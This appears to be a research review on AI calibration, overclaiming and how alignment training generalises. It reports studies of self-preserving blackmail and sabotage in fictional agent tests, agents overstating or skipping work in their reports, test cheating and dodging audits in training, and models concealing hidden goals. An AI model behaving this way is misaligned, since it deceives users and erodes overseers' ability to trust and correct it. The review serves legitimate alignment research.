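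With this method, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 65% on the general questions to 42% on the medical ones, and its AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.64. The accuracy of Ministral-3-3B, a much smaller model, fell from 36% to 20%, but its AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.65. Across all five models, Kapikiran and colleagues found that ranking did not get systematically worse as the questions became more specialised.

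That result is compatible with the large calibration error in law, since a model can rank its legal answers well and still be too confident in all of them. The ranking was also far from perfect, and it came from word probabilities that chatbot users do not normally see.

### Unanswerable questions and reasoning models

A test of caution can also use questions that have no definite answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 35,000 such questions. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is per kilogram, but leaves out the dog's weight. The researchers also made mathematics and science problems unanswerable by deleting the information needed to solve them.

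The researchers compared two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, with the ordinary models from which developers had built them. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They also abstained less on unanswerable mathematics and science problems, although their training had focused on these subjects. When the researchers let one of them, s1.1, reason for longer, it answered more problems correctly but did not get better at abstaining, and on one test it got worse.

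Published checkpoints of the model Tülu 3, saved at successive stages of training, helped show when its abstention changed. Abstention improved in most situations as the model learned from example answers and then from preferences. It fell after the model was trained on mathematics and instruction following using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

These findings suggest that careful checking in a subject makes a model cautious there only if caution is also rewarded. A program that checks mathematics answers may catch nearly every error, but it normally gives no reward for pointing out that a problem cannot be solved.

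Kirichenko and colleagues suggest another possible cause for part of the problem. Tülu's abstention on questions with missing details had already dropped sharply when it was trained on example answers, perhaps because the examples contained few such questions. A model trained on few incomplete problems may not abstain when given one, whatever the reward.

The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in writing but still gave a definite answer. The later study *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concluded that reasoning models can internally recognise that a problem has no solution but fail to say so. At least part of the problem is therefore in what the models report. A system prompt that described when to abstain made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more often, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it corrected the underlying weakness.

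A model that abstains less can be better or worse calibrated. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a test on factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, left 81. On questions that both attempted, R1 had a lower ECE (0.32 compared with 0.50). But after Qwen2.5-14B was trained on examples of reasoning, its unanswered questions fell from 1,136 to 102 and its ECE rose from 0.60 to 0.69.

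### Giving way to users

Models also accept a user's mistake more readily on some topics than on others. In *PARROT*, Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025) asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions from 13 domains. They asked each question once on its own and once with a confident claim from a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician, that a wrong option was correct. They counted how often the model's second answer matched the false claim.

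The best-known contrast in Celebi and colleagues' results is between international law, at 94%, and elementary mathematics, at 43%. They present their domain figures as averages over all the models, but the 98% they give for global facts can't be one. GPT-5 matched the claim only 9% of the time in that domain and GPT-4.1 only 15%, so the average could not exceed 92%. The figures for global facts and international law are the same as those for GPT-4, a model from 2023, and the elementary mathematics figure is probably GPT-4's too.

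| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 98% | 9% |
| International law | 94% | 5% |
| Professional law | 93% | 8% |
| Abstract algebra | 86% | 2% |
| Elementary mathematics | 43% (probably) | 0% |

GPT-5 seems to show a weaker version of the same pattern. Across all domains, 47 of its 1,302 answers matched the false claim, but it had already chosen 35 of those when no expert was present, so it switched to the expert's answer only 12 times. Its figures by domain may therefore mainly reflect where it makes mistakes on its own. GPT-4 switched to the expert's answer about 920 times.

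Ease of checking does not explain GPT-4's results well. GPT-4 accepted the false claim on 86% of algebra questions, even though many of them have exact answers. Celebi and colleagues suggest that models defer to authority when they are unsure, which would fit the gap between elementary mathematics and abstract algebra. That explanation fits international law less well, since reported accuracy there without pressure was 85%, above GPT-4's overall 72%.

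The wording of the false claims also changed with the domain. A claim from an experienced attorney may carry more weight than one from a mathematician, because people usually defer to lawyers but expect mathematicians to show their working. Cheng and Reshidi's model of sycophancy predicts differences between topics, but so do all these other explanations.

### Overclaiming about finished work

An agent's report on its own work is harder to check than an exam answer, because the reader has to find out what the agent did. In August 2026, *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the same 178 requests, which scientists had sent to a commercial research assistant. Three AI judges scored every attempt after reading the final answer and a summary of the agent's actions, and they could open the files the agent had produced.

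The judges could tag an answer for overclaiming when it overstated the quality, completeness or certainty of the work. They used this tag in 31.4% of their assessments, more than any other failure tag. The table also gives the average score, out of 10, that they gave each model's work for overall quality.

| Model | Assessments with the overclaiming tag | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.4% | 8.04 |
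| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.7% | 7.46 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 27.3% | 2.78 |
| Grok 4.5 | 27.5% | 6.96 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.8% | 7.17 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.6% | 7.61 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 34.6% | 4.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44.2% | 3.86 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 68.2% | 5.84 |

All nine models worked on the same requests, so the mix of subjects cannot explain the differences between them. Ability does not explain them well either, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna produced work of similar quality, but Opus 5 received the overclaiming tag more than three times as often. Opus 5 also checked its own work about 24 times per attempt, so frequent checking did not prevent overclaiming. Brueckner and colleagues conclude that developers can probably train models to report their work more honestly, but they cannot say which training choices caused the differences.

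Scientific fields differed less in overall quality, with averages between 5.9 and 6.1. The sharpest difference between fields was in statistical errors, which the judges tagged in 8.4% of assessments in the life sciences and 1.1% in chemistry and materials. Of the attempts with this tag, 92% were also tagged for overclaiming. The difference between fields may arise because life scientists ask for statistical tests more often, and only 17 of the 178 requests came from chemistry and materials.

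The judges found more overclaiming when a request came with files (33.9%) than when it did not (25.4%). This may be because files made the work harder, since the average score fell from 6.36 without files to 5.85 with them, or because files made overclaiming easier to detect. A judge can open a spreadsheet to see whether it supports the agent's summary, but has less to check a purely verbal answer against. Uneven detection can therefore distort the evaluation in the same way that it distorts training, and a low rate of overclaiming in a hard-to-check domain may only mean that the judges missed it.

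The judges also disagreed with each other. At least one applied the overclaiming tag to 54.4% of attempts, but all three applied it to only 12.9%. Two of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were also being tested. Sol was the strictest judge overall, but it was markedly less strict with its own work than with other models' work. Even if every tag on Sol's work came from the other two judges, they would have tagged it in only 9.6% of their assessments, so Sol's leniency toward itself probably doesn't explain its low overclaiming rate.

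The rate for Claude Opus 5 is less certain. Sol gave Opus 5 an average of 6.40, while the other two judges gave it 8.15 and 8.29. Since Sol made a third of all assessments, it could in principle have produced nearly all of the tags on Opus 5. No human expert scored the work, so nobody knows which judge was more accurate.

### One user's account of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 post for Redwood Research makes the most direct claim that poor checking causes overclaiming. He often used the two models on long, difficult projects with little supervision, and he warns that the problems are more common and more visible in such use than in ordinary programming.

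In one case, Opus 4.5 was asked to reproduce a published experiment and test several extensions. It often skipped substantial parts without saying so in its report. On large tasks, its reports tended to list many completed steps, sometimes with check marks, and to play down or omit what was missing. The parts it skipped were usually difficult and hard for a program to check. Opus 4.6 had the same problem, but less severely.

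Greenblatt suspects that this behaviour comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that graders cannot check well. If failing at a difficult step lowers the reward more than leaving it out unnoticed, the model learns to skip the step without saying so. He presents this as a guess and had no records of how Anthropic graded the tasks.

When he asked the model directly whether it had followed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. It also responded more readily to a hint from a person than to criticism from an AI reviewer, which it often met with excuses. This behavior is consistent with approval seeking, but a direct question may also prompt the model to recheck the instructions.

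A model with no tendency to oversell could still wrongly report that it had finished a long task if it lost track of the work. The unfinished work appeared mostly after the model had been working for a long time, often as it approached the limit on how much text it could process at once. Greenblatt also says he often cannot tell whether a failure reflects misaligned behaviour or limited ability.

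He estimated a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks that were similarly demanding for the models of the time, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it.

The results for Claude Opus 5 four months later suggest that Anthropic's models still overclaimed, though the doubts about the judges apply here too. The results don't show whether overclaiming had decreased, because Brueckner and colleagues did not test Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Greenblatt had also heard from other users that overselling was less of a problem with OpenAI's Codex, which is consistent with the low rates for the two GPT-5.6 models.

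### Separating rater care from other causes

Subjects that are hard for raters to check are often hard for models too. They may also appear less often in training text, and researchers may test them with different kinds of questions. Any of these differences could produce overconfidence in tax law even if raters had checked every subject equally well.

Matching questions would remove some of these differences. Researchers could compare a model's stated confidence on tax and arithmetic questions that have the same format and that it answers correctly equally often. They could also match questions by how common the relevant facts are. Zong and colleagues similarly grouped general-knowledge questions by how popular their subjects were. Their prompts encouraging abstention reduced the share of wrong answers more for obscure subjects than for popular ones.

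Even after matching, a difference between subjects might predate the ratings. Comparing the same model before and after training on ratings would help to rule this out. Suppose its overconfidence rises from 15 to 35 points in tax law but only from 10 to 14 points in arithmetic. The ratings might explain the 16 points by which the gap between subjects grew, but not the 5-point gap that existed before training. Checkpoints such as those of Tülu 3 make this comparison possible for some open models.

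The researchers would then need the detection rate for each subject. They could measure it on the model that supplied the ratings or, if people supplied them, on similar raters working under the original conditions. Rater care would be a more convincing explanation if, among subjects with similar accuracy, overconfidence had grown most where detection was poorest. Subjects that are hard to answer but easy to check, such as advanced mathematics, would be especially useful because hard subjects are usually hard to check too.

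To study overclaiming, researchers could compare tasks that have an automatic test with tasks that don't, choosing ones the agent completes equally often. Experts would need to inspect all the results thoroughly, including those that an ordinary grader would find hard to check. Otherwise, the agent might appear most honest on the tasks where the experts were least able to detect overclaiming.

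## Whether honesty and caution extend beyond the situations trained

Developers also train language models to be honest about their own conduct and to refuse harmful actions. This training, too, covers only some of the situations where people will use them. Several experiments have tested how far its effects extend, usually by training a model in ordinary conversation and then testing it as an agent that uses tools.

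### A gap in Claude 4's training

In 2025, Anthropic published tests using fictional scenarios in which models from several developers sometimes did serious harm. In one test, a model handling a company's e-mail learns that an employee called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. Some models, including Anthropic's own Claude 4 family, threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe.

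*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three explanations for the behaviour. Alignment training, which aims to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless, might have rewarded it by accident. The behaviour might have spread from other training, such as training in programming. Or alignment training might not have covered the situations where it occurred, so Claude fell back on what it had learned from internet text, which includes many stories about dangerous AIs.

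They concluded that the gap in coverage was largely responsible. The vast majority of Claude 4's alignment training was ordinary chat without tools, which had been enough for models used mainly for chat but not for agents.

One test gives the model a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, although it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. Its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on which character it was playing, so whether training covers a situation depends on more than the subject of the conversation.

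Kutasov and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning improved behaviour on these tests, which they take as evidence against the other two explanations. But that experiment used only training tasks that target harmlessness, so it doesn't show whether training in programming or other skills had contributed to the problem.

### Training on the test and training on advice

Kutasov and colleagues tried training Claude on situations like those in the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival system. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses, after another model had removed any in which the AI took the unethical option. The average rate of misconduct on three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

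Every response in that dataset showed an acceptable action. To get better responses, the researchers added instructions to the prompts, for example to act transparently and acknowledge uncertainty about what to do. They deleted these instructions before training. The AI in the new responses still refused to misbehave, but it more often explained its decision in terms of ethics and values. Training on the best of these datasets cut misconduct to about 3%.

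| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, ordinary responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, responses that reason about values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the advice dataset, the user faces a dilemma and the model only has to discuss it. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be allowed to disrupt without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure because it does not know enough about the grid, and suggests how the engineer's colleagues could work one out. In the tests, the model faces the dilemma itself and has the tools to act on its decision.

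The advice dataset produced the same improvement as the test-like dataset with about one twenty-eighth of the text. Its advantage was clearer in a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misconduct. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misconduct in that audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result.

A developer who looked only at the three original tests would have missed this difference. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like scenarios can make misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be an example. Anthropic trained it on such scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which received the newer kinds of training instead. The two models also differ in other ways, so this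 comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

### Why the advice worked

Advice did not help much unless the responses were good. To produce them, Claude drafted a dilemma, improved the wording of the prompt and wrote a response. It then checked the response against the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act, and rewrote it to fit. When the researchers skipped improving the prompts, the trained model's rate of misconduct was 2%. When they skipped the final rewrite, it was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

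Training the model on conversations about users' dilemmas almost ended its own misconduct as an agent when the responses had been carefully reviewed, and barely changed it when they had not. This comparison is the closest the study comes to varying how carefully someone checks the training data, but it is only indirect evidence about uneven raters. The reviewer was a model that rewrote responses, not a rater who rewarded them, and it did not check some subjects more carefully than others.

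The study also shows how a gap in ratings can persist after a developer notices it. The researchers tried using their RLHF reward model to select responses to the test-like scenarios, but this worked even less well than removing the unethical responses. They believe the reward model, like Claude, was poor at judging what behaviour was appropriate in this setting. Adding the missing situations may not help much if the reward model that scores the responses has never learned to judge those situations.

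Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour works better than showing the behaviour alone. The better responses may also have differed in tone, openness or deference to people, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of teaching the reasons. The number of examples does not explain the result, because some comparisons gave similar results when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts.

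Varying the training conditions also helped. The basic reinforcement learning tasks covered many topics, but most contained a harmful request and little or no system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The researchers added descriptions of tools and more complex system prompts to some of these tasks, without changing the user's request. The model then improved slightly but significantly faster on the misconduct tests, even though the tools were never useful. Because the researchers added the tools and the new prompts together, the effect of the tools alone is unknown.

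### The same examples can teach different values

Examples of good behaviour usually fit more than one rule. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this by training two copies of a small model on different documents about how it should behave. One set attributed the model's cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things. Both copies then learned from the same conversations, in which the model might, for instance, prefer cream cheese to Brie.

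The copy given documents about affordability then favored cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the other copy gave more pro-American answers to economic and cultural questions.

Corrections to a model's bluffs about arithmetic are ambiguous in the same way, because they fit both narrow rules and a general rule against bluffing. The cheese experiment suggests that which rule a model learns can depend on what it learned earlier about the purpose of the examples.

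Li, Wichers and colleagues applied the method to tests in which a company's e-mail agent discovers that it may soon be replaced and can try to prevent this by doing harm. They wrote a specification that discussed fear of termination and explained why a good end may not justify harmful means. They trained two open 32-billion-parameter models on documents about this specification, and then on single-turn conversations that followed it. The average rate of misconduct fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5 and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3. When they trained the models on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, the rates were 48% and 14%, respectively.

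These conversations involved no tools, so the models carried what they had learned into a different kind of task. However, the specification dealt with self-preservation, the main temptation in the tests, so the documents did cover the tests' subject.

The advantage over training with written reasoning also shrank as the number of conversations grew. With the largest datasets, Qwen3 reached nearly zero misconduct with or without the documents. Only harder tests could show whether the documents still made a difference.

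In a further experiment, Li, Wichers and colleagues compared three specifications with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third split the rules into many subrules and was as long as the second. Both longer versions reduced misconduct, but the explanations did more than the subrules to stop models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with only the rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

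### Documents about how AIs behave

A model also learns what to expect of AI systems from the text it is trained on before any alignment training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how much this matters by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. About 1% of one model's training text consisted of invented articles, stories and papers about AIs that behaved well when the stakes were high. Another model's training text included material about AIs that behaved badly.

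The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as resisting a shutdown. On questions that resembled the invented documents, the model with no added documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding documents about good behaviour lowered the rate to 9%, and adding documents about bad behaviour raised it to 51%. On questions with no matching documents, those about good behaviour cut the rate from 40% to 6%, while those about bad behaviour left it at 40%.

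These results show transfer to new scenarios, but every test was a choice between two written options. Tice and colleagues later gave all the models the same chat training, which included examples of safe behaviour. After that, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained earlier on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with no added documents.

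The later training slightly increased misaligned choices in the model that had read good examples. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the safety examples in that training, which dealt mainly with toxic content and dangerous requests, and the test scenarios, which involved deception and the pursuit of power.

Kutasov and colleagues found a similar benefit from training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In another experiment, a model trained on the constitution stayed ahead of one without that training throughout later reinforcement learning.

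The model had still not fully adopted the character in the documents. It answered differently when the researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what the model itself thinks. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same gap. A model can therefore describe honest behaviour for Claude without always answering as Claude would.

A follow-up from OpenAI, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, was less encouraging. It describes three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. One was trained on about 230,000 of the documents on well-behaved AIs that Tice and colleagues had released, another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and the third on neither. All three then learned to reason from examples and RLVR, mainly in mathematics and programming.

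On questions like those in the original study, the version with good examples still behaved best and the one with bad examples worst, but the gaps were smaller. The effect of the bad examples tended to disappear after reasoning training. In chat tests, which included real conversations that had led ChatGPT to deceive, the two versions usually scored about the same. Both did at least as well as the version with no added documents, so training on documents about alignment may have mattered more than whether the AIs in them behaved well.

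The agent tests included programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. The three versions' average results across all the agent tests did not differ significantly.

The studies gave their models different training after the documents, which may explain part of the disagreement.

| Study | Subject of the documents | Training afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | AIs that behave well in dilemmas | General chat, with some safety examples | Misaligned choices at 9%, compared with 34% without the documents |
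| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, and stories about good AIs | General chat | Blackmail down from 65% to 19% |
| Li, Wichers and colleagues | Principles about self-preservation | Conversations that follow those principles | Misconduct by agents at 5% and 7%, down from 68% and 54% |
| OpenAI | AIs that behave well in dilemmas | Mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training | No significant difference on agent tests |

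OpenAI deliberately left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. But Li, Wichers and colleagues found that documents or conversations alone had much less effect than both together. Documents may work mainly by shaping what a model learns from later examples, and if so, they would do little without those examples. In the work of Kutasov and colleagues, the reinforcement learning that preserved the benefit also rewarded harmless behaviour, unlike training in mathematics and programming.

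The documents also differed in content. Training on documents that explain a developer's principles may carry over to new situations better than training on stories about particular choices. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of document under the same later training.

### From admitting errors to admitting hidden objectives

The experiments on blackmail and sabotage test restraint more than honesty. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) studies whether a model that learns to admit factual errors will also admit to pursuing a secret goal.

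The researchers wrote 385 school-level questions in 12 subjects, each with a right and a wrong answer, which gave 770 short conversations. In each one, the model answers a question, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on both of the model's turns, so it learned to give some wrong answers and then to admit them.

They then gave the model tasks of 20 to 150 turns, with an ordinary goal from the user and sometimes a hidden one in the system prompt. For example, an agent booking travel had to choose American Airlines even when it cost far more. In the same prompt, the researchers told the model to keep the hidden goal secret. After the task, they asked the model whether it had a hidden goal.

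The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden goal. The trained model almost always admitted it, and falsely confessed in at most 1% of the tasks that had no hidden goal. Its F1 score, which falls if a model denies real goals or invents false ones, was 0.98, compared with 0 before training. When questioned further, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of the hidden goal, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

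Here, honesty generalized far beyond school questions. It generalized further than it did in the lie-reporting training at Anthropic described earlier, which was much less effective on types of lie outside the training data.

When the researchers trained the model only on the admissions, without training it to produce the wrong answers, detection fell sharply on two of the four tasks and the model revealed no details on any of them. They suggest that an admission teaches more when it corrects a mistake the model would itself have made. Kutasov and colleagues similarly found that examples of good behaviour reduced later misconduct more when an instruction to be ruthless came before them.

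Raters in RLHF also judge answers the model wrote itself, so their corrections might be the more effective kind. However, Li, Phuong and Tan used example conversations rather than reinforcement learning.

The other variation used very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. The effect on honesty mostly disappeared when the admissions matched the facts but contradicted what the model appeared to believe. Much of it returned when the admissions matched the model's apparent belief but contradicted the facts.

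This matters for training on ratings, because a rater with an answer key rewards true statements whether or not the model believes them. On easy questions the model's beliefs are usually true, so checking facts can also teach honesty. But when the model is confidently wrong, checking may teach it a new fact or to say what the rater wants, without making it more likely to report its own beliefs. The experiment used only questions on which the model's beliefs were false, so the effect could be much smaller in a normal mixture of questions.

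Li, Phuong and Tan give several reasons for caution. The model had to disobey its system prompt to confess, and the training made it somewhat less obedient in general. In a separate test with conflicting instructions, it followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72%. They doubt that lower obedience was the main cause of the confessions, but better tests would let a model confess without breaking a rule.

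The hidden goals were also written in the prompt. A model that had picked up a goal during training might be less likely to disclose it, or might be unable to describe it. The trained model reported what the prompt had told it to do, whether or not it had succeeded, so the tests measured honesty about instructions more than honesty about actions. Training did not change how likely the model was to carry out the hidden goal. The model disclosed less when the questions were about harm, perhaps because RLHF had made it less likely to call itself harmful.

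### Results in practice

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, the Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The recent problems Lindsey mentions include AI systems trying to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

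Training a model against a specific failure can also reduce that failure in new tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

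This does not contradict Lindsey's judgement. Each agent worked on one failure and could optimise for several benchmarks of it at once, so the training covered that failure broadly. Chen and colleagues also chose failures that existing benchmarks can measure. A model trained this way against deception in conversation might still exaggerate what it had done on a long task if none of the benchmarks tested for that.

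### From calibration to alignment

Calibration is easier to study than honesty about conduct because an evaluator can check a model's answers against an answer key. Suppose an agent sorts a freelancer's 200 receipts and reports that it checked them all, left some out because they were duplicates, and that nothing else needs her attention. A log of its actions can show whether it opened every receipt. But whether duplication was its real reason depends on what happened inside the model, and whether anything else needed her attention depends partly on what she would have wanted to know.

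Where a log exists, a developer can treat part of the problem as calibration. The agent could state how likely it is that its work is complete, and the developer could score that estimate against an inspector's verdict. Missed errors would distort this score, as they do for factual answers. If the agent has only a 20% chance of having finished, and inspectors notice unfinished work 30% of the time, it gets the best Brier score on average by stating 76%. The agent may also influence the detection rate more than a model that answers exam questions does, because its report affects where the inspector looks.

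No log records an agent's motives. Li, Phuong and Tan could mark confessions as true or false only because they had written the hidden goals themselves. Even when a log records exactly what a model did in a test, the model may behave differently elsewhere. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests in 2026, Anthropic tried to reproduce their conduct. In the reproductions, the models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. The surroundings were in fact simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

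As with calibration, good results in the situations that training covered are weak evidence about other situations. Two versions of CALIBER were almost equally well calibrated in mathematics, but their calibration differed greatly on obscure facts. Similarly, two of the datasets for Claude had the same effect on the misconduct tests but different effects in the wider audit.

An evaluator also has to distinguish better judgement from a general change in behaviour. A model can reduce its ECE by lowering its confidence in every answer, and an agent can avoid blackmail by taking no action at all. The low rate of false confessions in *Spilling the Beans* shows that the model had not simply learned to confess every time.

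The amount of transfer is harder to generalise. Calibration usually transferred only in part, but that is not strong evidence that honesty about conduct will transfer poorly too. Nothing in the alignment studies suggests that the two should transfer to the same extent, and honesty might transfer more easily in some cases. A model with a hidden goal in its prompt only has to report what it has read, whereas a well-calibrated model has to identify which of its answers are doubtful.

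Good calibration is not strong evidence that a model will be honest about its conduct. GPT-4.1 denied having a hidden goal even though the goal was in its context, so the denial did not come from uncertainty. Training it to state accurate confidence in factual answers might not have changed that denial.

The most hopeful alignment results also concern gaps in training, where nobody had rewarded the bad behaviour as far as the researchers could tell. But raters who fail to notice an agent's exaggerations reward them, and training on good advice would have to compete with those rewards. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards in tasks that encourage it. If Greenblatt is right that Claude's overselling came from tasks that graders could not check well, it is an example of this harder case, in which training rewards the bad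 behaviour.

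## Ways to spread checking and correct calibration by domain

Careful checking is expensive, so a developer has to choose which answers to check carefully. A small budget spread evenly across domains can leave every domain with too little, even though an even spread seems the natural fix for raters who check unevenly.

### Sharing out a fixed budget

Suppose arithmetic and tax law supply equal numbers of questions, detection rises in proportion to spending, and a developer can afford an average detection rate of 35% across the two domains. A hedged answer earns a reward of 0.6, so hedging can earn more than answering confidently only where raters catch more than 40% of errors.

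| Use of the budget | c in arithmetic | c in tax law | Hedging pays in arithmetic if p is below | Hedging pays in tax law if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 0.35 | 0.35 | Never pays | Never pays |
| All spent on tax law | 0 | 0.70 | Never pays | 0.43 |
| Spread evenly, and a caught error costs 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Without a penalty, the model learns caution in tax law if checking is concentrated there, but in neither subject if checking is spread evenly. Concentrating the checks works only if the model can learn a separate rule for tax law. If it learns one rule for both subjects, its incentives depend on the average of 0.35, and bluffing is the better strategy however the developer divides the budget.

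A larger checking budget makes the choice between even and uneven checking closer. If raters catch 60% of errors in both domains, hedging scores better than a confident answer when the model's chance of being right is below 33%. If they catch every tax error and 20% of arithmetic errors, which is the same average, hedging scores better below 60% in tax law and never in arithmetic.

Concentrating checks on one domain loses its advantage when the model states a confidence figure and the developer scores it with the Brier score, because there is no threshold to cross. If the model is right 60% of the time in both domains, an even detection rate of 0.35 leaves it overconfident by 26 points in each. Putting all the checking into tax law leaves it overconfident by 12 points there and 40 in arithmetic. The average is the same, but the Brier score penalizes large gaps more than proportionally, so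 overconfidence adds 0.068 to the score with even checking and 0.087 with concentrated checking.

### Random audits and heavier penalties

Rare, heavy penalties seem to work less well in actual training than in theory, where a large enough penalty makes up for a low detection rate.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested this while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with RLHF. An ordinary reward model scored most responses, and two stronger ones together acted as the auditor. An audited response received the auditor's score, minus a fine if the ordinary reward model had overrated it by more than a set amount. The researchers audited 2%, 5% or 20% of responses at random and lowered the fine rate as audits became more frequent, so that the rate times the chance of an audit stayed constant.

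AI judges then compared the trained model's responses with those from before reinforcement learning. They preferred the trained model's responses 66.6% of the time with no audits, 67.2% when 2% of responses were audited, and about 71% when 5% or 20% were. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to unstable training, since a rare, very large fine lets a few responses dominate an update. Auditing 5% of responses without fines gave 68.0%, so most of the gain came from the fines. The judges rated general quality, so the experiment doesn't show whether audits improved calibration.

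*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where random audits failed. The researchers trained a model on programming problems after it had learned to cheat in about a quarter of its answers, for example by supplying its own test function for the grader to run. A passing answer earned a reward of 3.5, an honest failure 0.5, and a caught cheat −2.5. The researchers ran the full tests on 33% of the passing answers. When they picked these answers individually at random, 46% to 56% of all answers were cheats near the end of training.

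The size of the penalty may explain much of this. With a 33% chance of an audit, cheating still scored about 1.5 on average, three times as much as an honest failure. For the two to average the same, cheating would have had to score about −5.6 when caught.

Li and colleagues did much better with the same penalty when they audited whole groups of answers, starting with the problems where the fewest answers had passed. Cheating fell to nearly zero within about ten steps, and they used about half as many full checks. GRPO gives a passing answer a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group pass. In a group of 16, an undetected cheat has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only answer that passes and 0.56 if twelve answers pass, so checking it corrects more in the first case.

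Random audits can work with a suitable correction. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a task whose ordinary checker looked only at the last two digits of an answer. A training method that audited a random quarter of the accepted answers raised correctness and reduced cheating. In a second task, Li and colleagues found that random audits with a much larger penalty also reduced cheating, but accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 points lower than with concentrated audits.

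Targeted audits don't always work better than random ones. When Wang and colleagues audited responses on which two reward models disagreed strongly, they gained about as much per audit as with random selection. There was weak evidence that the model had learned to keep its responses just below the audit threshold, though the difference from random audits could be due to chance.

Neither study divided its audits between domains. If careless raters approve nearly every tax answer, a rule of first auditing the groups where the fewest answers pass would direct most checks to arithmetic. A developer could reserve some of its audits for each domain and apply the rule within it.

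### Better raters and better tools

Experts are the obvious choice for checking tax answers, but it is hard to say how many more errors they would catch than laypeople, because the studies of raters described earlier did not give both groups the same answers with known errors.

Tools have a clearer measured benefit, at least for factual claims. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes 80.6%. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, but only 60.5% on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. People were right on 71.3% of those, so using their verdicts there raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

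Accuracy rose to 91.3% when raters could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found, which implies they were right on about 85% of the 280 sentences. But when they saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence as well, they relied too much on the AI. As raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them worse.

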